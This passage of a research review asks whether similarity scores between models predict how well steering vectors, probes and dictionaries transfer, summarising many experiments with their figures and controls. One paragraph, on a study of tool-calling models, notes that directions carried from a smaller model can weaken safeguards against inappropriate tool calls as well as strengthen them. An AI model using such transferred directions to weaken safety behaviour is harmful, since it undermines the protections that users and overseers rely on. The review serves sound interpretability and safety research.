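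A close fit to the pairs can't replace these controls, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can fit a good deal of noise. On a scale where 1 is an exact rotation, Murphy and Brostow's rotations between language models scored 0.77 on true pairs and 0.40 on shuffled ones.

### Carrying words between language models

Murphy and Brostow's main experiment uses the Jacobian lens, which gives every word in a model's vocabulary a steering vector without any example texts about that word. The score of word $t$ is the inner product of the final activation with $u_t$, the word's unembedding vector. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) of the final activation with respect to the activation at an earlier layer, averaged over many texts and positions. A small push $\delta$ at the earlier layer changes the final activation by about $J\delta$, and so changes the word's score by about

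$$u_t^{\top} J\,\delta = (J^{\top}u_t)^{\top}\delta$$

Among pushes of a given length, this increase is largest when $\delta$ points along

$$v_t = J^{\top}u_t$$

which is the vector the lens assigns to the word. Murphy and Brostow averaged $J$ over 256 short passages from Wikipedia. Every word that two models share then supplies a pair of vectors for fitting a map.

Jacobian-lens vectors transform like probes when the coordinates change, so a map fitted on them can be wrong for ordinary steering vectors. For example, if B stretches A's formality axis tenfold, a Jacobian-lens vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 0.1)$, while a steering vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 10)$.

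Murphy and Brostow formed 56 source-receiver pairs from 17 language models in five families. Each pair joined models of similar size from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. No test word shared a stem with a fitting word, so if "teach" was a test word, "teacher" could not be a fitting word. They set the length of each push to the typical distance of the receiver's activations from their mean.

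In the middle layers, the rotated vectors made the intended word the most likely of 2,500 candidates in 95.5 per cent of tests, compared with 98.2 per cent for the receiver's own vectors and 91.7 per cent for the best linear map. In late layers, the rotated vectors did slightly better than the receiver's own. But raising one word's probability is a fairly easy test when the interventions are this large.

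The side effects on other words are harder to reproduce. For each held-out word, Murphy and Brostow compared how the rotated vector and the receiver's own vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. The rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map scored 0.85 and 0.78, and rotations fitted on shuffled pairs scored no better than zero. The rotation's correlation was therefore about 92 per cent of the best linear map's, which does not mean it reproduced 92 per cent of the effect of the receiver's own vector.

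These correlations are higher than the 0.44 to 0.51 that Murphy and Brostow found when they steered each model with its own vector and compared side effects between models. In their comparison, the two vectors passed through different later layers, whereas here both act in the same receiving model. A transferred vector can therefore do almost exactly what B's own vector does, while having side effects in B that someone who tested it only in A would not expect.

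Most of the linear map's advantage came from unequal stretching. Murphy and Brostow rescaled each model's vectors to have roughly equal variance in every direction, fitted the rotation, and then restored the receiver's variances:

$$C_B^{1/2}\,R\,C_A^{-1/2}$$

$C_A$ and $C_B$ are the two covariance matrices and $R$ is the rotation. This raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77, almost as high as those of the best linear map. The result supports the idea that the models differ by a rotation plus stretching along each model's own axes. A distance-based score such as the Gromov-Wasserstein cost would count that stretching as dissimilarity.

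Single words are an easy case because each model has an output that corresponds directly to the concept. A smaller experiment by Murphy and Brostow is closer to the sentiment example. They built vectors for seven character traits in four instruction-tuned models by subtracting average activations, the usual method for a sentiment vector. They then transferred the vectors between models using a rotation fitted on the activations for 6,000 single words, excluding words that named the traits. Across 12 source-receiver pairs, every trait they could test moved in the right direction, with an average of 0.57 of the native effect (95 per cent interval 0.38 to 0.78). A map learned from isolated words can therefore preserve part of the effect for a broader property.

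### Carrying words into image models

Murphy and Brostow also moved word vectors from language models into three kinds of image model: Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures; SDXL, which draws pictures from a text prompt; and 19 vision transformers trained without any text to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. The table gives the results, including transfer from the classifiers to language models.

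| Receiver | Measure of effect | Rotation | Best linear map | Native vector | Rotation as share of native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, middle layers | intended word is the likeliest candidate | 95.5% | 91.7% | 98.2% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL | names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% | 88% |
| SDXL | draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% | 62% |
| Text-free image classifiers | rise in the class's score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 | 23% |
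| Language models, from image classifiers | rise in the class name's score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 | 20% |

The steering vector in the Qwen3-VL test was the vector for a new object minus the vector for the object in the picture, such as "elephant" minus "dog". This difference was rotated and added to the activations for the image patches. When it was added to only one half of a picture with two dogs, the model named the new object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs never achieved this. The vector affected more than the object's name, because it also changed answers to indirect questions, such as whether the object has wheels. Where the two objects differ, the model answered as it would for the new object in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent without steering.

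Which map worked better depended on the strength of the push. At 0.05 times the typical size of the patch activations, the linear map succeeded 85 per cent of the time and the rotation 72 per cent. At 0.08, the rotation rose to 87 per cent and the linear map fell below 85. The table shows each map's results at a strength chosen using other objects.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, which may have given their activations a structure like that of language models. This explanation does not apply to the text-free classifiers, and with them the transferred effect fell to about a fifth of the native effect. It was still positive in all 437 combinations of classifier and language model, in both directions, and shuffled pairs produced almost no effect.

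The scores in the last two rows are in nats, a logarithmic unit in which each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The transferred vectors' rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the intended class relative to a typical other class by about 22, while the native vector's rise of 13.5 multiplies them by over 700,000. The transferred vectors carried the general kind of object across more reliably than the particular object. Closely related classes shared about two thirds of the transferred rise, and the intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance.

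### Word statistics and untrained layers

All these models might agree about words because they reflect which words occur together in ordinary text. Murphy and Brostow tested this by removing the part of each language model's similarity table that word co-occurrence counts and GloVe vectors could predict. The CKA between language models in late layers fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. The output vocabulary seems to contribute more, since re-initialised layers in their study reached 0.57. Residual connections carry the trained unembedding vectors back through even random layers. Both controls measure only similarity, so they don't show what happens to steering.

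Rotated GloVe vectors made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 51 per cent of tests, although GloVe has no layers to process text. Vectors from the Jacobian lens reached 74 per cent when Murphy and Brostow limited the rotation to the same 300 dimensions, and 87 per cent without that limit. The gap was smaller in SDXL, where GloVe reached 43 per cent and the Jacobian lens 55 per cent. The word statistics captured by GloVe are therefore enough for a large share of the transfer of common objects, and the language models' layers add the rest. In a control with the image classifiers, replacing the trained layers with random ones cut the effect from 6.39 to 1.81 nats, so most of the effect depended on what those layers had learned.

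The self-supervised vision models DINOv2 and DINOv3 failed at the alignment step, and Murphy and Brostow report no attempt to steer them. V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder also trained without labels, did align with other video classifiers, and rotated action vectors worked when transferred to it or from it. Its developers had trained a classifier with four attention layers on top of the encoder, while Murphy and Brostow gave the DINO models a single linear layer. Self-supervised training alone therefore can't explain the failure, and how the added classifier uses the activations may matter more.

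For CLIP and SigLIP2, which match images with captions, the alignment seemed to come from the text encoder. When Murphy and Brostow compared image encoders through a trained text encoder, those with random weights agreed with one another about as well as trained ones did.

### Languages and behaviours within a model family

Models from one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so transfer between them should be easier. Chen and colleagues tested this with a small and a larger model from each of three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2). They fitted linear maps with an offset between the two models' activations, training both directions together and adding a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back didn't recover the original.

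As a first check, they fed mapped activations into the receiver's later layers and measured its error (loss) at predicting the next token. GPT-2 medium had a loss of 2.77 on its own activations and 3.08 on those from GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small's own loss was 3.07, so the larger model's later layers could not make up for information missing from the smaller model's activations. The Gemma pair did worse, with the 9-billion-parameter model's loss rising from 2.36 on its own activations to 3.28 on those from the 2-billion-parameter model, whose own loss was only 2.52.

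Chen and colleagues still used this Gemma pair to transfer steering vectors for the language of a reply. For each language, they subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on 100 translated passages. They then measured how often the steered model answered in the intended language when given prompts that didn't specify a language. The transferred vectors worked on average, but they did about as well as native vectors for some languages and had almost no effect for others. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following general instructions about format transferred less well.

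Probes were easier to move than steering vectors. Averaged over eight classification tasks, probes trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia and moved to the 160-million-parameter one without retraining were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. A probe only has to separate two groups of activations, whereas a steering vector has to produce the right response in all the later layers.

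Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a simpler map by least squares, using the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens shared by both models instead of activations. The reasoning is that residual connections carry part of any added vector directly to the final layer, where the unembedding vectors are used to compute each word's score. If the map matches those vectors between models, a steering vector carried through it should favour the same words.

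When vectors for seven behaviours were moved from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models into the 8-billion-parameter one, increasing their strength usually changed the probability of choosing the matching answer much as it did with the receiving model's own vectors. One behaviour was impatience, meaning a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The reverse of a transferred impatience vector lay close to the unembedding vectors for "wait" and "waiting". Between GPT-2 models of different sizes, transferred vectors reduced toxic text about as well as native ones in most cases.

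Lee and colleagues' evidence is weaker than Murphy and Brostow's because they report no controls using a random vector or a map fitted on shuffled tokens. Murphy and Brostow's data also show a limit of the kind of map Lee and colleagues use, a linear map fitted on unembedding vectors. Between model families, such maps reproduced side effects with a correlation of 0.68 in middle and late layers, but only 0.44 to 0.48 at 20 to 33 per cent depth. Maps fitted on vectors for the layer itself reached 0.85 to 0.86 at that depth.

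Lee and colleagues also compared the distance tables of token embeddings between models in the same family. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and mostly high for Llama 3, but low for Gemma 2. They tried steering only in GPT-2 and Llama 3, so their results don't show whether it would fail between models with low similarity. Some of Chen and colleagues' language vectors worked between Gemma 2 models, which suggests that low similarity doesn't always prevent transfer. But their map used activations from deep layers, where the geometry may be more similar across models than it is for token embeddings.

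### Transferring whole dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder can move between models as well. Chen and colleagues map an activation of the larger model down to the smaller one, apply the smaller model's autoencoder, and map the result back up. Because all the maps are linear apart from offsets, this amounts to a new autoencoder for the larger model. If $W$ maps up and $V$ maps down, each dictionary direction $d_i$ and each direction $e_i$ that the encoder uses to detect a feature become

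$$d_i \rightarrow W d_i, \qquad e_i \rightarrow V^{\top} e_i$$

The transferred autoencoders reconstructed activations better than random ones but clearly worse than native ones. In the Gemma pair, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 with the native autoencoder to 0.42 with the transferred one. Part of the gap arises when the source model has fewer dimensions than the target. Pythia-70m has 512, so its dictionary can cover at most 512 of Pythia-160m's 768, however good the map is. Chen and colleagues also used the transferred dictionary as a starting point for further training, and reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation, including the computation needed for the map.

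To see which features transfer, they then had a language model write versions of each sentence with the same structure but different content, such as a list of pets in place of a list of fruit. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and a feature for food would be semantic. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its estimated contribution to the next-token prediction in GPT-2 small and its transferred copy's estimated contribution in GPT-2 medium.

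Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Most of the features that transferred very well were semantic, but so were most of those that hardly transferred at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. The classification is noisy because it depends on the rewritten sentences, and a correlation doesn't show that adding the feature would have the intended effect. Still, the pattern resembles that of the language vectors, whose average success was a poor guide to success in a particular case.

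In one example of the problem with later layers, a transferred feature kept its original function but gained another. In GPT-2 small, the feature switched off an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens. After the transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off a later head, but it also activated another one, and Chen and colleagues could not explain why.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) aim to reuse the labels that people or automated tools have attached to dictionary entries. Their atlas is a labelled sparse autoencoder for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They fitted maps from it to three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500,000 texts that both models processed. A user can then pick an atlas entry by its description and find the matching parts of the Llama model.

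The entry for chess terms led to Llama units that responded most strongly to commentary on chess games and, in one version, to a text about a chess program. The entry for dreams led to units that responded most strongly to a sentence about vivid dreams in one version and, in another, to a more loosely related text about someone who takes a vision for a hallucination caused by tiredness.

Steering was harder than finding features. Steering with a single atlas entry often produced incoherent text, including endless repetition. Puri and colleagues got better results by combining several related entries and adding the resulting vector at five layers. A map accurate enough to locate a concept may therefore be too imprecise for steering with a single direction.

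### Limits in a harder setting

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied language models that call software tools, for example to look up or change records. They built a direction associated with inappropriate calls in a smaller model and mapped it into a larger model of the same family. They fitted each map on 1,024 harmless inputs run through both models. Transferred directions can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them.

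When used to discourage inappropriate calls, the transferred intervention lowered their rate by 7.7 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.2 in Llama-3.1-70B. Bonás and colleagues couldn't run this test on Qwen3.5-27B because the Qwen models made too few inappropriate calls for them to select an intervention strength. The effect was smaller in Ministral even though its map predicted the receiver's activations much better, with a normalised error of 0.25 against 0.60 for Llama. A low prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee a large effect. These two pairs don't rule out that map quality matters, since Ministral made fewer inappropriate calls to begin with and received a weaker intervention.

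The maps also discarded much of each vector. To reduce noise, Bonás and colleagues kept only the 256 main directions of variation in each model. In the smaller Llama model, these contained 42 per cent of the squared length of the direction they wanted to transfer. The behaviour they were steering depended largely on directions that vary little across ordinary inputs, and a similarity score computed over the whole cloud of points gives such directions little weight.

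The controls support the advice to compare against more than a random vector. In the larger models, random directions changed the rate of inappropriate calls by at most 1.6 percentage points, but in one comparison a direction built from shuffled behaviour labels had a larger effect than the transferred direction. The transferred direction would have looked far more specific than it was if random vectors had been the only control.

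The measurement was also uncertain, because language models decided which calls were inappropriate, without human checks. Two of these judges disagreed on 59 per cent of the candidate responses from Llama-3.1-70B, and the reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points depending on the judge. Directions built in the larger model itself were sometimes better and sometimes worse than transferred ones. The method requires access to the receiver's activations to fit the map, and to its behaviour to choose the strength. With that much access, a researcher could often build a native vector instead. Transfer is most useful when other steps take the most work, such as labelling concepts or training a large dictionary.

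### Maps fitted on known pairs

All of these experiments used known pairs. Murphy and Brostow matched thousands of words, Lee and colleagues matched 100,000 tokens, and the others ran both models on the same texts. None of them tested whether a Gromov-Wasserstein solver could find the pairs if they were hidden. Their successes show that a usable map between the models exists, but not that a low unpaired cost would have indicated this, or that the coupling behind that cost would have led to the same map.

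Some transfer is also possible between models whose distances look unrelated. Murphy and Brostow compared language-model activations for objects with Qwen3-VL's image-patch activations for the same objects. The correlation between the two similarity tables was 0.07, below their chance threshold of 0.12. Yet a rotation fitted on paired activations for 512 words made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 41 per cent of tests. Here, even a similarity score that used the true pairs would have wrongly suggested that nothing could transfer.

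In a direct test, a researcher would hide the true pairs, compute a coupling from distances alone, fit a Procrustes map to it, and use that map to transfer the sentiment vector into B. Repeating the transfer with a map fitted on the true pairs would show how much transfer was possible, and repeating it with a map fitted to a random coupling would show how much of the effect came simply from perturbing B.

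## Whether similarity scores predict which interventions transfer

A sentiment vector from model A may work almost as well in model B as B's own vector, or it may do almost nothing. To find out, a researcher has to fit a map between the models and run an experiment for each pair. A similarity score can be computed from activations alone, so it would save much of this work if it reliably predicted how well vectors transfer.

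A similarity score could help a researcher choose a source model or a pair of layers, but not a concept, because it is a single number for two whole clouds of activations. If model A's sentiment vector works in model B and its formality vector doesn't, the CKA and the Gromov-Wasserstein cost are still the same for both vectors.

### Choosing a vision encoder

The best case for prediction comes from vision-language models, which connect an image network, the vision encoder, to a language model through a small network called a projector. *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* studies which of 18 encoders would give the best combined model. For each encoder, it compares the angles between images inside the encoder with those between texts inside the language model, after scaling both sets of angles to the same median. Its version of the Gromov-Wasserstein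 cost uses absolute rather than squared differences.

The study then trained more than 60 complete vision-language models and tested them on nine benchmarks. The Gromov-Wasserstein cost tracked final performance better than the baselines, which included the encoder's size, its accuracy at recognising images, RSA, canonical correlation analysis and nearest-neighbour overlap. The study calls the cost's correlation with performance strong and the baselines' correlations weak to moderate.

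Eighteen encoders is a small sample for comparing predictors. For example, a correlation of 0.6 across 18 independent encoders would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.83. The study also selects separately among encoders below and above 500 million parameters, which leaves fewer in each comparison.

A theorem in the study gives a reason to expect the relationship. Let $g$ be the best possible projector, and let $\mathrm{GW}_\infty$ be the largest mismatch in distances under the coupling that makes this largest mismatch as small as possible. Let $\rho$ be the largest distance between $g$'s output for an image and the text that the coupling assigns to it. For two images $x$ and $x'$ with assigned texts $y$ and $y'$, the triangle inequality gives

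$$d(g(x), g(x')) \;\le\; 2\rho + d(y, y') \;\le\; 2\rho + d(x, x') + \mathrm{GW}_\infty$$

If no two different images are closer than $r$, dividing by $d(x,x')$ shows that $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most

$$1 + \frac{2\rho + \mathrm{GW}_\infty}{r}$$

A projector that stretches distances less is simpler in one sense, so it may be easier to learn. But the theorem concerns the largest mismatch, while the study ranks encoders by an average. Also, a low cost makes the bound small only if the coupling pairs roughly the right items. If the coupling pairs a caption about a truck with a photograph of a dog, $\rho$ is large for any good projector, even when $\mathrm{GW}_\infty$ is zero.

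The main difference from transferring a steering vector is the training that follows. The standard recipe first trains the projector and then adjusts the encoder and the language model together, so the language model can learn to use the encoder's output. When a researcher adds A's sentiment vector to a frozen model B, B's later layers can't adapt to it. Benchmark performance also averages over many abilities, so an encoder could do well even if it lacked a particular feature. The study is good evidence that the cost can help researchers choose components to train together, but only indirect evidence about interventions on frozen models.

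### One pair of models, several amounts of transfer

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved probes between 11 instruction-tuned language models from five families, which form 110 ordered pairs. Their sentiment probe is the difference between the average activations for 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. A second kind of probe picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, using the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions. They tested this probe on ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

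They transferred each probe between models using a ridge regression map, and varied only the unlabelled texts used to fit it. The receiver's own probe improves on the model's ordinary answers, and for the two question sets, the table gives the share of that improvement that the transferred probe achieves.

| Texts used to fit the map | Sentiment accuracy | TruthfulQA, share of native gain | ARC, share of native gain |
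|---|---|---|---|
| 600 maths word problems | 57.5% | 15% | −66% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine areas | 81.7% | 77% | 16% |
| the ordinary questions, plus similar texts from other datasets | 88.6% | 82% | 73% |
| the ordinary questions, plus texts from the task itself | 89.6% | 98% | 88% |

The receivers' own sentiment probes were 89.5 per cent accurate on average, so the best transferred probes matched them. The negative ARC figure means the transferred probe was worse at choosing answers than the model was without a probe.

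Every row uses the same models, so any similarity score computed on a fixed set of texts is also the same in every row. At the layers where these probes operate, the average linear CKA between models was 0.84, against 0.02 for shuffled pairs. Even with that high score, transfer ranged from complete success to complete failure. Researchers could reasonably compute similarity on texts from the task instead, such as film reviews for a sentiment probe, but Armstrong and colleagues computed theirs on the ordinary questions.

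They explain the differences between rows by coverage, meaning how much the texts used to fit the map vary along the probe's direction. Ridge regression shrinks directions in which those texts vary little. Let $a_i$ be the part of the probe along the $i$-th main direction of the source activations, $s_i$ the total squared variation of the fitting texts along it, and $\lambda$ the ridge penalty. The coverage score is

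$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\,\big(\tfrac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

For example, suppose a probe has a component of length 3 along a direction with $s = 99\lambda$ and a component of length 4 along a direction in which the fitting texts never vary. The map keeps 99 per cent of the first component and none of the second, so $c = 2.97/5$, or about 0.59. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models' activations are linearly related up to noise, the carried probe's expected error comes only from the part that coverage measures as missing.

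Coverage explains the poor ARC result in the second row. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the map was fitted on questions alone, while the probe's input is a question followed by a candidate answer. Over all pairs, maps and random seeds, the correlation between coverage and transfer was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment.

Most of that correlation comes from differences between maps. When the map was built the same way for every model pair, coverage barely predicted which pairs would transfer better on TruthfulQA or sentiment (correlations of at most 0.27 in absolute value). It did predict this on ARC when the map included task texts (correlation of 0.71), because larger source models both covered the task better and transferred more. Researchers can use coverage to judge whether the map needs more texts, but usually not to choose a source model.

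### Whether similar pairs transfer more

Armstrong and colleagues found that similar models were easier to map onto each other. Across the 136 pairs of 17 models, RSA had a correlation of 0.65 with the fit of a linear map at the depth where the probes operate. A map's fit on the probe's own texts had a correlation of 0.67 with transfer on both ARC and TruthfulQA.

These two results don't imply that RSA predicts transfer. If $r_{12}$ and $r_{23}$ are two correlations with a common variable, the third can lie anywhere in the range

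$$r_{12}r_{23} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}$$

With 0.65 and 0.67, that range runs from about −0.13 to almost 1. The link is weaker still because the 0.65 comes from comparing pairs of models under one mapping recipe, while the 0.67 also reflects differences between recipes. Armstrong and colleagues measured RSA, CKA and transfer but don't report a correlation between either similarity score and transfer.

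Their comparison of model families gives a rough substitute. Models from the same family were more alike, with an average RSA of 0.71 against 0.53 for different families. When the map used only ordinary questions, probes for ARC transferred better within families, at 45 per cent of the native gain against 11 per cent across families, though the intervals were wide and overlapped. For TruthfulQA, the figures were 78 and 77 per cent. Once the map also included texts from the task, the difference disappeared for both, and transfer was almost complete for nearly every pair, which leaves little variation for a similarity score to predict.

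A different measure did rank pairs by transfer for a fixed map. Armstrong and colleagues replaced B's activation with A's mapped activation and measured the KL divergence between B's next-word predictions before and after the replacement. Pairs with lower divergence tended to show more transfer, with correlations of −0.64 for ARC and −0.53 for TruthfulQA. This measure requires fitting a map and running B's later layers, so it is closer to stitching than to CKA or the Gromov-Wasserstein cost. The later layers can matter because a model's activations can align with those of other models even when the directions that control its output don't, as happens with DINOv2.

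### Size, tokenizers and the direction of transfer

A useful similarity score would have to add to what simpler facts about the models already predict. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), such facts predicted a related kind of transfer well. Gorbett and Jana passed the final activations of one instruction-tuned model through a linear map with an offset, then used another model's frozen output layer to turn them into text. Across 34 pairs of models, text quality had a correlation of 0.898 with the rate of exact token matches and 0.822 with the Jaccard index, which measures tokenizer overlap as the number of shared tokens divided by the number in either vocabulary. Source models with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced worse text regardless of the tokenizer.

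Part of the tokenizer effect may come from how Gorbett and Jana built the pairs for the map. They paired each token with the other model's token that ends at the same character or, if no token ends there, with the next one that ends after it. If one model splits "unhappy" after "un" and the other keeps it whole, the first model's activation for "un" is paired with an activation computed from the full word. Mismatched tokenizers could therefore produce a worse map even between models with similar features.

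The direction of transfer mattered too. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.2-1B answered 42 correctly by itself and Qwen2.5-7B answered 70. Combining Qwen's activations with Llama's output layer gave 69 correct answers, while combining Llama's activations with Qwen's output layer gave 28. CKA, RSA, mutual nearest neighbours and the Gromov-Wasserstein cost give the same score in both directions, so none of them could have predicted this difference.

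The experiment's design partly explains the asymmetry, because the source model does nearly all the computation before the output layer. A steering vector changes an activation that B has computed itself, so a small source model may matter less. But Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern for ARC probes. When the map included task texts, every source model with at least 2.6 billion parameters transferred 86 per cent or more of the native gain on average, while results for the two smallest ranged from −25 to 89 per cent across receivers.

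Gorbett and Jana also report that their linear alignment failed almost entirely in early and middle layers. This seems to conflict with the results of Armstrong and colleagues and of Murphy and Brostow, who transferred interventions successfully in middle layers. One plausible explanation is that replacing a whole activation requires the map to preserve everything the receiving model needs, whereas transferring a probe or a steering vector requires it to preserve only one direction.

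A common tokenizer and architecture don't guarantee success either. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) tested a linear map from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one, and the transfer didn't succeed. Both models split text into identical tokens, so tokenization couldn't have misaligned the paired activations. The task required several steps of reasoning, which may have been too hard for such small models.

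*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares representational similarity with transfer more directly, in four models. These models were more similar to one another than randomly initialised models were. For the three pairs of decoder-only models, a trained projection found the right activation in 45 to 50 per cent of cases. The effects of inserting the projected activations during text generation depended on the architecture. Four models form only six pairs, too few to establish whether the more similar pairs transferred better.

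### Choosing layers

A similarity score that doesn't rank pairs of models could still be useful if it showed which layers to connect. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to choose these layers, using 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The paper's own method, MATCHA, learns how much each source layer should contribute to each target layer, and can change those contributions from one prompt to the next. It then applies one learned map from the source model's coordinates to the target's.

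One baseline kept this design but set the contributions by CKA, giving more weight to source layers that scored as more similar to the target layer. Another matched layers by relative depth, so the layer halfway through one model corresponds to the layer halfway through the other. The table shows how often the mapped activation retrieved the correct one.

| How the method connects layers | Models of similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
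|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA, learned for each prompt | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| weights set by CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| hierarchical optimal transport | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.037 |

Relative depth, which needs no measurement, did better than CKA in all three groups. This counts against using CKA to weight layers, but using only the layer with the highest CKA might give a better result. The weights came from a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. Without extra sharpening, a layer with a CKA of 0.9 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of a layer with a CKA of 0.5, so the baseline blends many layers.

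The map between coordinates mattered about as much as the choice of layers. Command-V, an earlier method, also connects layers by relative depth but fits a separate linear regression for each pair. Its retrieval score for models of similar size was 0.541, almost the same as the score with CKA weights.

The last row uses hierarchical optimal transport, which matches individual coordinates by their activations for every pair of layers, then uses the resulting costs to match the layers. It isn't a result for the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, because the method doesn't compare distances between prompts in one model with distances between prompts in the other.

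Retrieval can also be a poor guide to whether an intervention works. Suppose a map preserves a review's sentiment exactly and replaces everything else with the average. It sends hundreds of positive reviews to nearly the same point, so retrieval almost always fails, but a sentiment probe is as accurate as before. Another map could preserve enough detail to identify every review and still lose a small sentiment component. Sudakov and colleagues therefore also transferred a probe for detecting false answers and a steering intervention, and report that MATCHA did better than all the baselines on both.

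### Probes, steering vectors and individual concepts

Even for one pair of layers and one concept, a probe and a steering vector can transfer to different degrees. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with truthfulness and sentiment in their three models. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the receiver's own performance above chance. The transferred mean-difference vector kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria they fixed in advance. If the tendency is real, a score that predicts how well probes transfer will often overestimate how well steering vectors transfer.

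Some concepts also transfer better than others between the same two models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports results by language for vectors moved between Gemma models. When steered with its own vectors, the 2-billion-parameter model answered in Czech 42 per cent of the time and in Bulgarian 31 per cent. With vectors from the 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2 and 1 per cent. How often a language appears in web text helped predict the differences between languages. A similarity score computed over the whole cloud of representations could not have predicted them, because it was the same for every language.

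A score for the concept's own direction might predict transfer better. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) built one steering vector for a concept from text and another from images, in models that generate both, and tested whether each vector worked in the other medium. Both vectors were in the same model, so their cosine similarity could be computed without a map between spaces. Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layers, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.38 with transfer. The ordinary correlation was 0.22, which would have a $p$-value of about 0.08 even if all 63 points were independent.

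The strength of the relationship also depended on the model and the direction. In one model, UniAR, the rank correlation was 0.76 for vectors moved from text to images. The similarity between the two vectors is therefore a modest predictor on average, and perhaps a good one in some models. But computing it requires a native vector in each medium, so it saves less work than a score that doesn't need the receiver's vector.

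An apparent relationship between similarity and transfer can also come from weak source probes. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes for 17 languages and applied each one to the other 16. Transfer fell as the grammatical distance between languages grew ($r = -0.66$). But the languages farthest from the others also had the least accurate probes ($r = -0.74$), and four probes were no better than chance in their own language. Some of the decline may therefore have nothing to do with transfer. Steering worked better than random directions, but its effect didn't follow grammatical distance.

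### Designing an adequate test

A test for the Gromov-Wasserstein cost would start with the transferred share of the native effect, but measure it from the effect of a map $W_{\text{sh}}$ fitted on shuffled pairs instead of from no steering. With $v_B$ again as B's own vector and $Wv$ as the transferred one, the net transferred share is

$$T = \frac{E(Wv) - E(W_{\text{sh}}v)}{E(v_B) - E(W_{\text{sh}}v)}$$

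Suppose 30 per cent of B's completions are positive without steering, 80 per cent with its own sentiment vector, 54 per cent with the transferred vector and 40 per cent with the shuffled map. Measured from the unsteered rate, the transferred share would be 24/50, or 0.48. The net share, measured from the shuffled-map rate, is 14/40, or 0.35.

Controls can reverse the conclusion. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counted an effect as specific only if every control direction had less than half the effect of the real direction. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the mapped directions in that study changed behaviour, but random and perpendicular directions changed it about as much.

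The share is unreliable if the native effect is small. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal with all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The success rate was 65.7 per cent at baseline, 68.0 per cent with native vectors and 71.0 per cent with transferred vectors. These rates put the transferred vectors' gain of 5.3 percentage points at 230 per cent of the native gain of 2.3 points, but the difference between transferred and native vectors wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.14$). A test should therefore set a minimum native effect in advance. Armstrong and colleagues did this for their question-answering probes, which had to improve the receiver's accuracy by at least five percentage points.

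The researcher should compute every similarity score before fitting a map or steering either model, and choose the layers by a fixed rule such as relative depth. Otherwise, searching for layers where steering works could also select layers with good scores. The Gromov-Wasserstein settings should be the same for every pair, and each cost needs a null comparison. The matching rate should be a separate predictor.

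The cost then has to compete with model size, family and tokenizer overlap. A simple statistical model for the transfer of concept $k$ from A to B is

$$T_{ABk} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{AB} + \gamma^{\top}z_{AB} + \eta_k + m_A + n_B + \varepsilon_{ABk}$$

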